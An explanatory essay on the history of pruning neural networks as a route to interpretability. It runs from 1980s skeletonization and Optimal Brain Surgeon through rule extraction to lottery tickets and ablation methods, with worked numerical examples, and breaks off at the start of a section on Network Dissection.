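# Pruning neural networks to understand them, and why researchers turned away from it

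## What pruning removes and what it was hoped to reveal

Pruning means removing parts of a trained neural network, which can be single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Engineers do it mostly to save memory, time and electricity, and Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) survey a large literature with those aims in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*. From 1988 on, a smaller group of researchers hoped that a network cut down far enough would become simple enough for a person to look at what was left and see how it worked. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) mention this early hope in one sentence and add that progress towards it has been limited. They nevertheless remove most of a language model in order to understand it, one behaviour at a time.

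### A small network and a transformer

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs.

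A small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of two units, A = max(0, 2x₁ + 0.1x₂) and B = max(0, x₂ + 4), and one output, y = A + B. When x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, A is 6.2, B is 6 and the output is 12.2. The values of A and B for a particular input are their activations. The network has five weights: 2, 0.1 and three 1s (one on x₂ inside B, and one each on A and B in the final sum). The 4 is a bias. Training finds these numbers by running the network on examples, measuring its error and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The gradient, which lists how steeply the error changes with each weight, gives those directions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 61 million weights.

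Most language models are transformers. Later work on how transformers work internally tends to use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from some positions in the text to others. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is an ordinary network of units like A and B, which works on each position separately. A final step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

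Each head adds its output to a sum, so removing a head removes a term, much as removing B would remove a term from y. Every later layer then receives a different sum from the one it received in training, which causes many problems.

### Choosing what to cut

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, so each layer keeps its size. Structured pruning removes whole units with all their connections, or whole heads or layers. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) explains the practical difference for engineers, which is that structured pruning leaves an ordinary dense calculation that can run faster immediately. For someone trying to understand the network, unstructured pruning leaves the same units with fewer connections, while structured pruning leaves fewer units.

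Choosing which weights to delete by their size takes the least computation. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. In the small network, this removes the 0.1, and the output on the example input drops from 12.2 to 12. Another method uses the gradient to predict the effect of deleting a weight. The output changes with that weight at a rate of x₂, which is 2 here, so the predicted change is 2 times 0.1, or 0.2. A third method deletes the weight, runs the network again and measures the change in output, which is also 0.2.

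The three scores can easily give different results. If x₂ were 2,000, the same small weight would add 200 to unit A's input. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to magnitude pruning because small weights can be necessary for low error. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, which describes an early method for trimming units, had already pointed out that a unit with large outgoing weights may matter little. The effects of those weights may cancel out, the units they feed may already be saturated so that more input changes little, or the unit's output may vary so little that a constant could replace it.

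Mozer and Smolensky argued that we want to know how well the network performs with a given unit and without it. Measuring this exactly takes a pass through the training data for every unit. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla considered the same exercise prohibitively laborious for individual weights, even though their network had only about 2,600 free parameters. Both teams therefore estimated the damage from derivatives. More recent methods often learn a mask, a set of on/off switches with one for each part of the network. The switches are trained to keep performance high while leaving few of them on.

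Pruning usually alternates with retraining. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, trained the remaining weights further (fine-tuning), and then repeated the last two steps. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the connections before accuracy fell. Retraining after a single aggressive cut allowed a fivefold reduction, and repeating the cycle allowed a ninefold one. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours to train the original network.

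So most of that reduction depended on changing the weights that stayed. Although this is harmless in a product, it is a problem when pruning is meant to explain the original network, because the remaining weights may have learned to perform the task differently. How much they can change depends on the procedure. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) contrasts brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which severely limits new learning, with resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training and training again, which lets the network form new representations. Hassibi and Stork give an example with two weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the second weight, and retraining then enlarges the first. Their own method deletes the first weight and uses a formula to enlarge the second. Someone who studied the two results would draw opposite conclusions about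 which weight mattered.

A mask avoids this problem if the weights under it stay frozen. Whatever it keeps is then literally a piece of the original network.

Pruning methods also differ in what they are meant to preserve. Whole-network pruning is meant to keep everything the network does, so researchers check the result on the full range of data. Single-behaviour pruning keeps only what one chosen task needs, and the result isn't expected to do other tasks. For example, Conmy and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where it favours two-digit endings above 17. Their search, a form of circuit discovery, kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections between parts. Researchers usually retrain what remains after whole-network pruning, but usually don't after single-behaviour pruning.

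### Switching a part off

Ablation means switching off part of a network during a run and observing what happens. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, which use damage to a brain region as a clue to its function. In a network, though, researchers must replace the part's output with something else, and their choice affects the result.

Suppose the small network has three reference inputs, with x₂ equal to 0, 1 and 2. Unit B then outputs 4, 5 and 6, with a mean of 5. The table shows how three kinds of ablation of B affect the original example (x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2).

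| Method | Value put in place of B | Output y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 6 | 12.2 | none |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 6.2 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 11.2 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, with the value from the input where x₂ = 0 | 4 | 10.2 | −2 |

B's activation of 6 consists of its average, 5, and its departure from that average on this input, 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the departure. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies this decomposition to attention heads. If a bias could have supplied the steady 5, the drop of 6 under zero ablation greatly overstates how much information B contributes about the input. Mean ablation of a single unit can also be made permanent by deleting B and adding 5 to the output, which leaves the network one unit smaller.

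Zero ablation is usually criticized on the grounds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part's output, a complaint that appears in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that zeroing an irrelevant head in a transformer can shift the residual stream so far that relevant later layers malfunction. In its experiments, maintaining good performance required more parts under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Mean ablation can also supply a value that the part never produces. If a unit outputs only 0 or 10, equally often, its mean is 5, which later layers never receive from it. Resample ablation supplies a value that the part does produce, but for another input. In the table, B's 4 signals that x₂ = 0, which is false here.

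Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. On sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something, the best constant for the median head or MLP layer did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. On this evidence, much of the importance that the standard methods assign to a part comes from the replacement value. Zero ablation can still be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* kept it because the mean ablations it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and treated large effects only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

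### The argument for pruning as explanation

Mozer and Smolensky wrote that anyone who opens up a network sees "a big pile of goo", its organisation "obscured by the sheer number of units and connections". They wanted to describe networks by a few rules, and thought that for this purpose a simple network that is right in 95% of cases might be preferable to a complex one that is always right. Hassibi and Stork likewise suggested that pruning might help answer the criticism that neural networks are unintelligible. Frankle and Bau later stated the idea as a hypothesis to test. The argument is that most parts of a trained network are unnecessary and hide its mechanism, so removing them reveals it.

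Plenty of evidence supports the claim that most parts of a network are unnecessary, at least for accuracy. AlexNet stayed as accurate after pruning removed eight ninths of its weights. But a network can be using a part it doesn't need. If B in the small network were replaced with two identical copies, each making half of B's contribution, removing one and doubling the other's weight would leave the output unchanged, even though both had been in use. Pruning therefore shows only that a network can stay accurate without a part once the rest has adjusted, not that the part did nothing.

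The claim that unnecessary parts hide the mechanism assumes that networks are hard to understand because they have so many parts. If single units serve several unrelated purposes, as they do under superposition, a network with fewer units is not necessarily easier to understand and might be harder. One of Frankle and Bau's rival hypotheses is that a network with too few parameters has to compress what it represents, which obscures concepts that a larger network would have kept separate.

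Even if both premises hold, the conclusion needs one more: that the network left after pruning works the way the original did.

### Three tests

Three questions are therefore worth asking about any pruned network: is it small, can a person read its parts, and is it faithful to the original?

To be useful for understanding, a pruned network has to be small enough for a person to study. A person could go through sixty-eight connections by hand, but the pruned AlexNet still has 6.7 million weights, a ninth of the original number, which is far too many.

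Readability is harder to measure. Frankle and Bau used network dissection, which compares the regions of an image where a unit responds strongly with regions that people have labelled, such as "sky" or "wheel". A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap of the two regions is more than 5% of their combined area. This threshold is low, and the method tests units individually, so it doesn't measure how they work together.

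To measure faithfulness, Conmy and colleagues run the full model and the pruned one on the same prompts and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. In the pruned model, they give each removed connection the value it has on a different prompt. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, and a low value shows that the pruned model gives nearly the same answers on those prompts. Further experiments are needed to determine whether it reaches them by the same means.

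A compressed network only has to be small and accurate. Han and colleagues wanted networks to run on phones, where fetching a number from external memory takes several hundred times as much energy as adding two numbers, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether anyone can understand the surviving weights. An accurate pruned network may also be unfaithful to the original, because faithfulness means matching the original's outputs, including its mistakes. When Han and colleagues pruned VGG-16, another image classifier, its error rate fell from 31.50% to 31.34%. On 50,000 validation images that is a net gain of 80 correct answers, so the pruned network must have disagreed with the original on at least 80 images. An engineer would welcome the change, but someone trying to explain the original VGG-16 would have to ask what caused it.

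Pruning has to pass all three tests to explain a network, but it doesn't have to make the network more efficient. Conmy and colleagues say their techniques generally slow the model down.

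## Pruning small networks to read off their rules, 1988–2000

The researchers who first pruned networks to understand them used networks of a hundred units or fewer, mostly on tasks whose underlying rules were known. They could therefore easily recognise success by comparing the pruned network's rule with the known one. Their experiments give much less direct evidence about whether the network had followed the same rule before pruning.

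### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error on the training set without the unit, minus its error with the unit. They estimated relevance because measuring it directly for every unit is slow.

They imagined multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient α before it reaches the next layer. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network, so its relevance is the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. If the error changed linearly between those two values, the relevance would be exactly the negative of the slope at α = 1. Almost the same backward pass that computes gradients for training can compute this slope for every unit at once, without changing any α.

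The raw slope fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average that weighted the previous estimate at 80% and the latest slope at 20%. They also calculated relevance from the absolute difference between output and target, rather than the squared difference that training minimised. The squared error flattens out as the output approaches the target, so its slope is close to zero for the cases the network has learned best, which makes the units responsible for those cases look unimportant.

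In Mozer and Smolensky's procedure, the experimenter trains the network until every output is within a set margin of its target, estimates the relevance of each unit, removes the least relevant one, and trains the network again. The cycle repeats until the network has lost the number of units the experimenter chose in advance. Mozer and Smolensky thought a sharp rise in the lowest relevance might be a sign that removing the next unit would do serious damage, but they didn't build this into the procedure.

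Their simplest test, the cue salience problem, had four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Input A alone was enough to get every case right. The trained weights still followed the correlations, averaging 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 over 100 runs. Judged by these weights, B mattered about 40% as much as A. The estimated relevance, however, was 0.46 for A and between −0.03 and 0.01 for each of the others. Mozer and Smolensky concluded that relevance measures what a unit does for the network, while the weights only reflect the statistics of the training set. But the weight of 1.23 on B shows that the network was using an input it didn't need.

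In the rule-plus-exception problem, the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. A network with two hidden units learned to use one for the rule and the other for the exception. The rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49, and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the exception unit wrongly scored higher, 0.033 against 0.029, because the exception is the last case the network learns and still has the largest error. Cutting the exception unit would leave a network with a simple rule, "on when A and B are both on", that is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases. This is the trade of accuracy for simplicity that Mozer and Smolensky had proposed, but a person who studies only the pruned network would not learn that the original handled an exception.

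### Two answers to the train problem

Mozer and Smolensky's closest result to a discovery came from the train problem, in which the task was to tell eastbound toy trains from westbound ones by seven features. Either of two pairs of features was enough: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. They trained a network with seven inputs, one hidden unit and one output, then trimmed the inputs to two. In all 100 runs, the remaining inputs were one of the valid pairs. Only 2 of the 21 possible pairs are valid, so removing inputs at random would have succeeded in about 9.5% of runs. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

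The method worked perfectly for finding a short rule for the task. It is weaker as an explanation of the trained network, partly because the answer wasn't unique. Someone who saw only a skeleton that kept the long car and the triangular load would have no reason to suspect that an open car and white wheels worked just as well. More recently, researchers who prune language models to isolate one behaviour have found the same ambiguity.

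The unpruned network also hadn't been using either rule, although both describe the trains correctly. Six of the seven features were partly correlated with the direction of the train, and the network used nearly all of its inputs. It relied on just two features only after it was trimmed and retrained. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that the method had found "the minimal set of input features required to describe a category", which is a finding about the category rather than about how the original network made its decisions.

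In two tasks, Mozer and Smolensky found that training a larger network and pruning it was a more reliable way to get a network small enough to read than training a small one from the start. In the first task, two inputs selected which of four other inputs the output should copy. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn it in 17% of 100 runs, whereas networks that started with eight and were pruned to four never failed. The second task was to match random inputs to random outputs with two hidden units. Networks that started with two failed 17% of the time, and networks pruned from six failed 8.3% of the time, although pruning made failures more common on one of the ten training sets. Mozer and Smolensky were also somewhat surprised by how easily networks recovered from losing a hidden unit. Performance often stayed above the required level even without further training,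 whereas they had expected a network with spare units to spread the solution over all of them.

### Deleting a weight and adjusting the others

Skeletonization removes whole units. Le Cun and colleagues, and later Hassibi and Stork, wanted to judge individual weights. They could not use the slope of the error, because it is zero with respect to every weight once training has reached a minimum. They used curvature instead, meaning how steeply the error climbs as a weight moves away from its trained value. The Hessian matrix H contains these curvatures and has one row and one column for each weight. The diagonal entry hₖₖ gives the curvature when weight k moves alone, and the off-diagonal entry hⱼₖ gives how moving weight j changes the effect of moving weight k.

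For a small change δw in the weights, the error changes by approximately

δE ≈ g·δw + ½ δwᵀH δw

where g is the gradient. In Optimal Brain Damage, Le Cun and colleagues dropped the gradient term, because training had converged, and assumed that the error is close enough to quadratic for higher terms not to matter. They also assumed that the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each one, which removes all the off-diagonal entries of H. Deleting weight k changes it by −wₖ, so its saliency, or predicted cost, is hₖₖwₖ²/2. A small weight can therefore have a high saliency if the error curves steeply around it. The last assumption saved a lot of computation. For their network the full matrix had about 6.5 million entries, while computing the diagonal took about as much work as computing a gradient.

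The network read handwritten digits from postal codes. The summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the error grew faster than predicted, partly because the neglected off-diagonal entries became more important. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 60% of the parameters and keep almost the same performance on both training and test data. They also used the saliencies to guide their design, and were surprised to find that they could remove the whole second-to-last layer from an earlier version of the network with 10,000 parameters. Removing it raised the squared error on the training data tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. This showed them that the layer was unnecessary, but not how the remaining layers recognised a digit.

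Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps those entries and lets the remaining weights move to compensate for a deletion. To delete weight q, one looks for the change δw that raises the error least while bringing wq to zero. In symbols, one minimises ½ δwᵀH δw subject to δwq = −wq. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

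H δw + λeq = 0, so δw = −λH⁻¹eq

where eq is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then fixes λ as wq/[H⁻¹]qq, where [H⁻¹]qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse matrix. Putting this back in gives the adjustment to all the weights and the cost of the deletion:

δw = −(wq/[H⁻¹]qq) H⁻¹eq

Lq = wq²/(2[H⁻¹]qq)

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]qq is 1/hqq. The estimated increase in error from deleting weight q is then hqqwq²/2, as in Optimal Brain Damage, and the other weights stay the same. If the diagonal entries are also all equal, ranking weights by this increase is the same as ranking them by size, which is magnitude pruning.

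A unit with two weights shows what the off-diagonal entries do. Suppose it computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with trained weights w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.8. Each input has an average square of 1, and the product of the two inputs averages 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If the error is half the average squared difference from the target, then

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and H⁻¹ ≈ [[5.26, −4.74], [−4.74, 5.26]].

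Deleting w₂ and adjusting w₁ raises the error by 0.8²/(2 × 5.26), or about 0.061. The adjustment adds 0.8 × 4.74/5.26 = 0.72 to w₁, which becomes 1.72. Without it, deleting w₂ would raise the error by ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, about five times as much.

| Deleted | Weights after adjustment | Cost with adjustment | Cost without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ | w₁ = 1.72 | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| w₁ | w₂ = 1.70 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
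| both | none | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Deleting either weight alone increases the network's error only slightly, because the remaining weight compensates for the deleted one, but deleting both increases it a lot.

Someone who saw only the pruned unit would conclude that x₂ has no effect on the output, although the original gave x₂ almost as much weight as x₁. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the original outputs 1.8 and the pruned version outputs 1.72. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the original outputs 0.2, but the pruned version still outputs 1.72. Inputs of the second kind are rare in the data, so they add little to the average error. Retraining instead of using the formula wouldn't help, because in this example it would also bring w₁ to 1.72.

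The better estimate was a clear advance for engineering. Hassibi and Stork tested it on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining could not restore that ability in the other two. When training started from other initial weights, the other two methods sometimes chose the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. Hassibi and Stork called it wishful thinking to expect a network to "sort it all out" through further training after many wrong deletions. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later reported results that indicate why retraining a highly pruned network may make it perform worse.

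Optimal Brain Surgeon builds up the inverse of the Hessian one training example at a time, in a single pass through the data, which avoids inverting the matrix directly. The computation still grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with AlexNet's 61 million weights, the matrix would have about 3.7 quadrillion entries.

### The MONK's problems

Hassibi and Stork based their suggestion that pruning might make networks intelligible on the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks with data generated by logical rules. They compared their pruned networks with networks that had won an extensive competition on these tasks. The winning networks were already fairly lean because they had been trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights.

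| Task | Weights in the winning network | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Test accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

They reached these sizes without retraining, and accuracy on the training data stayed the same. They wrote that the pruned network was simple enough for someone to recover the rules behind the data.

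A network with four weights is small enough to study, but Hassibi and Stork didn't recover the rules themselves. They referred readers to the methods of Towell and Shavlik, who had tested a way of extracting rules that an expert can understand in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, as one step in a process that combines neural networks with rules people already have about the subject. The rules that Hassibi and Stork hoped to recover had generated the data, so recovering them would confirm that the network had learned the task. It wouldn't show whether the unpruned 58-weight network had organised its calculation in the same way.

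The largest network they pruned was a version of NETtalk, which learns to pronounce English text. They cut it from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. They presented this as evidence that the method works on practical problems and didn't mention extracting rules from the pruned network.

### From a pruned network to written rules

In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) trained a network with one hidden layer, pruned it, and converted what was left into if-then rules. They wanted to use neural networks to find patterns in large databases, where the usual objection was that nobody could check or interpret what a network had learned.

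The best worked example uses artificial records of people, each with nine attributes, including salary, commission, age, education and loan size. A person belongs to Group A if their salary falls in a range that depends on their age, and to Group B otherwise. Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 training records with small random perturbations.

They first turned every attribute into yes-or-no inputs. For salary and age, each input indicated whether the value reached a threshold, such as a salary of at least 50,000 or an age of at least 40. This produced 86 inputs, plus a constant input for the biases. The network had four hidden units and two outputs, and they counted 386 links in it, although their own formula for a fully connected network gives 356.

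During training, a penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The procedure then prunes links based on the whole path from an input to an output. Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit and v the weight from that unit to an output. The input is 0 or 1, and the slope of the hidden unit's function is at most 1, so deleting the first link changes the hidden unit's activation by at most |w|. This changes the total arriving at the output by at most |vw|, and because the slope of the output function is at most ¼, the output changes by at most |vw|/4. If the output was already close enough to its target, deleting a link with a small product can't change the classification. The procedure deletes all the links whose products are small enough, or the one with the smallest product if none are, then retrains the network and repeats. It stops when accuracy on the training data falls below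 90%.

Seventeen links remained, connecting seven inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. Lu and colleagues wrote that the network, though small, was "still very difficult to articulate". A unit with n yes-or-no inputs can receive 2ⁿ different patterns, or 128 for seven inputs. Each hidden unit's activation can also take any value between −1 and 1, so its possible states can't all be listed.

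Lu and colleagues dealt with the second difficulty by grouping each hidden unit's activations into a few clusters and replacing each activation with its cluster's average, checking that the network remained accurate. The three hidden units, H1, H2 and H3, then had three, two and three possible values, which gives 18 combinations. They listed the network's output for all 18 and used three conditions to summarise the combinations that lead to Group A. One of these conditions is that H2 equals 0 and H3 equals −1.

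They then worked backwards to the inputs. H2 equals 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40, and H3 equals −1 when commission is zero. Combining these gives the rule that people under 40 with no commission and a salary below 100,000 belong to Group A. The other conditions gave three more rules. They discarded another candidate because it required someone to be both under 40 and at least 60.

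| Age | Group A salary in the function behind the data | Conditions in the extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 | Salary 50,000 to 100,000; or salary below 100,000 and no commission |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 | Salary below 125,000 and no commission |
| 60 and over | 25,000 to 75,000 | Salary at least 25,000 and some commission |

The original function doesn't use commission, but in these records people with salaries of 75,000 or more receive no commission and everyone else receives some, so the rules are equivalent to the function. The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training records and 100% of the test records correctly. C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, classified 96.0% of the test records correctly and produced 18 rules, one of which used the size of the person's loan.

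The seven surviving inputs show how this came about. They are the salary thresholds 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 125,000, both age thresholds, and whether there is any commission. Pruning removed the salary threshold of 75,000, and the network uses the commission input instead. Apart from noise, the two inputs carry the same information, so a network that had kept the salary threshold instead would have been just as small and accurate. As with the trains, pruning picked one of two equally good descriptions. The choice would matter if an employer started paying commission to people with higher salaries. The pruned network also gives no evidence about which of the two inputs the full network relied on, or whether it used both.

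Lu and colleagues tested eight functions and recovered the first three exactly. On the fourth, where group membership also depended on education, their method was more accurate than C4.5, but only two of its five rules were always right. The weakest was right for 78.3% of the people it placed in Group A in a test set of 10,000. C4.5 was more accurate on the remaining four functions, by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also noted that their networks' accuracy had been higher before pruning than the figures they reported, and that a stricter threshold could preserve more accuracy but might give more complicated rules.

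Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, argued that extracted rules explain a network's predictions and that the network "can be understood" through them. Their evidence was that the rules kept the networks' high accuracy and were about as short as those from decision trees. Short, accurate rules help someone search a database or check a decision, which was NeuroRule's purpose, but they aren't necessarily faithful to the original network.

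When a hidden unit still has too many inputs after pruning, its rules become too long to use. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) trained another network to imitate the unit. The new network takes the same inputs, has its own hidden layer, and has one output for each cluster of the unit's activations. Setiono's method then prunes this network, extracts its rules, and splits any of its hidden units that still have too many inputs. Setiono applied the method to data from molecular biology and signal processing and reported reasonably compact rules with high accuracy. According to Lu and colleagues, most of their problems didn't need this step, but a genetic classification task with 60 attributes did. Each split makes the explanation of the original network less direct, because the unit's rules now come from a network trained to imitate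 it.

### The limits researchers saw at the time

Setiono and Liu acknowledged in *NeuroLinear* that their earlier algorithm works only with binary inputs, because it relies on each hidden unit's activation depending on a small number of input values. Salary and age therefore had to be converted into yes-or-no inputs. They modified the algorithm so that a rule could compare a weighted sum of several measurements with a threshold, though the network still had a single hidden layer.

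They demonstrated the new version on records of 297 heart patients. After pruning, the network had two hidden units and ten connections, and it classified 80% of the test patients correctly. It yielded two rules for a negative diagnosis, with positive as the default, but each rule involves a weighted sum of seven inputs. To make the rules easier to follow, Setiono and Liu worked out what they imply for particular groups. For one group of female patients, the diagnosis is negative if one measurement plus 21.87 times another is at most 90.07. The first measurement ranges from 94 to 200 in these data and the second is never negative, so no patient can meet the condition, and the rules diagnose heart disease in every woman in that group. The network's behaviour was still not obvious after pruning, because a reader can only work this out by comparing the rule with the range of the data.

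Retraining was another obstacle. Lu and colleagues reported that NeuroRule still took longer than C4.5 despite their efforts to speed up training. In *Generating rules from trained network using fast pruning*, Setiono and Leow (1999) noted that pruning before rule extraction usually involves retraining the network, which adds computing time. They proposed a method that needs no retraining and starts by using a measure of information to find the relevant hidden units. Skipping retraining also keeps the remaining weights from learning a different solution.

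Thrun raised the most far-reaching objection in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Most extraction methods turned each unit into one or a few rules, with its incoming weights as the conditions. This works best when units have few connections and are either on or off. But many networks have distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over several units carries the information. Thrun argued that single hidden units in such networks typically don't stand for "clear, logical entities", so they can't each be sensibly described by a rule. He considered the reply that people who want rules should build networks suited to extracting them. This would exclude most existing networks and discourage distributed representations, which many researchers credited for networks' ability to generalise.

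NeuroRule's example gives his objection some support, even though its network had only 17 links. H1 takes the value −1 for anyone with a commission, and also for people aged 40 to 59 with no commission and a salary below 125,000. No everyday concept covers both groups. The final rules are clear because Lu and colleagues combined H1 with H2 and H3 and removed all three from the description. Deleting links had left few enough combinations to list, but it had not given H1 a meaning of its own. Researchers studying superposition later returned to this problem in much larger networks.

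Thrun instead left the network intact and proved rules about its behaviour as a whole. His method gives every unit a range of possible values, then uses the weights to rule out values that are inconsistent with the others. Testing a rule means assuming that some input in the rule's range produces the opposite answer. If no consistent set of activations remains, this proves the rule for every input in that range. A user can start with a single example and widen the range step by step as long as the proof holds. This avoids pruning's faithfulness problem, because every proven rule is true of the original network.

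Thrun tried the method on a small network that had learned how a robot arm's five joint angles determine its position. He wanted rules that separated safe positions from ones where the arm would hit the table. Some of the rules were simple. Under one, the arm was safe whenever the second joint was at 90.5 degrees or less and the third at 27.3 degrees or less, which covers 17.1% of all possible settings. But the first 10 rules together covered only 30.2% of the settings on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, each new rule applied to a smaller region. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into short and accurate sets of rules.

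## Testing whether pruned image classifiers are easier to understand, 2015–2025

Researchers who pruned small networks in the 1990s usually knew which rules they were looking for. Nobody knows the rules that a large image classifier ought to follow, so later researchers needed other ways to tell whether pruning had made a classifier easier to understand. They counted units that respond to recognisable things, asked people to judge heat maps, and computed scores meant to stand in for human judgment. Light pruning improved the results slightly at best, and heavy pruning usually made them worse or had no clear effect.

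### Magnitude pruning returns for compression

Researchers returned to magnitude pruning because networks had become too large for more careful methods such as Optimal Brain Surgeon, whose matrix of curvatures would be unmanageable for AlexNet's 61 million weights. Han and colleagues based each layer's threshold on the spread of its weights, and set it lower for layers where pruning reduced accuracy more.

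AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A unit in a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes an activation at every position. A unit in a fully connected layer takes every output of the previous layer as an input. The fully connected layers hold about 96% of AlexNet's weights, and pruning removed 91% of the weights in the two largest. It removed between 16% and 65% of the weights in each convolutional layer, where the network detects visual patterns. Most of the ninefold reduction therefore came from the fully connected layers.

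Han and colleagues were pruning networks to compress them, but they noticed that in a small network for handwritten digits, most of the surviving first-layer weights were connected to pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are. As in the train problem, this indicates which inputs are useful for the task, but not how the network uses them.

### The lottery ticket procedure

When Han and colleagues retrained a pruned network, they started from the trained values of the surviving weights, because new random values gave worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried resetting the survivors to the random values they had held before any training. Their procedure has four steps:

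1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a percentage of the weights, choosing the smallest.
4. Set every surviving weight back to its value in the saved copy, and train again.

Frankle and Carbin usually pruned and retrained a network over several rounds, removing up to 20% of the remaining weights in most layers each time. At 20% per round, 64% of the weights are left after two rounds, 16.8% after eight and 10.7% after ten. They called the pruned network a winning ticket if it matched the original network's accuracy without needing more training steps.

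In one small network for handwritten digits, winning tickets learned fastest when about 21% of the weights remained, and they were still as accurate as the original network with 3.6% remaining. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random weights. Accuracy then began to drop with 21.1% remaining, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets, so the pattern of connections alone did not explain the result.

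The procedure had to change for larger networks. ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, produced no winning tickets when researchers reset its remaining weights to their initial values. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reported that the network matched its original accuracy with 70% of its weights removed if the remaining weights were reset to their values from epoch 4 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Frankle's 2023 thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reported that in large networks such subnetworks exist from some point in the first 5% of training.

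Because the weights go back to values from before most of the learning, a unit in the pruned network may end up detecting something different from the unit in the same position in the original. The choice of connections isn't unique either. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) applied several pruning methods to small networks that started from identical weights. Some methods produced networks that performed about equally well but shared few or no remaining connections. Fine-tuning the weights and resetting them also led to similar accuracy but left very different sets of connections.

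### Matching units to concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that Frankle and Bau later used to measure interpretability. The method relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled regions with about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.

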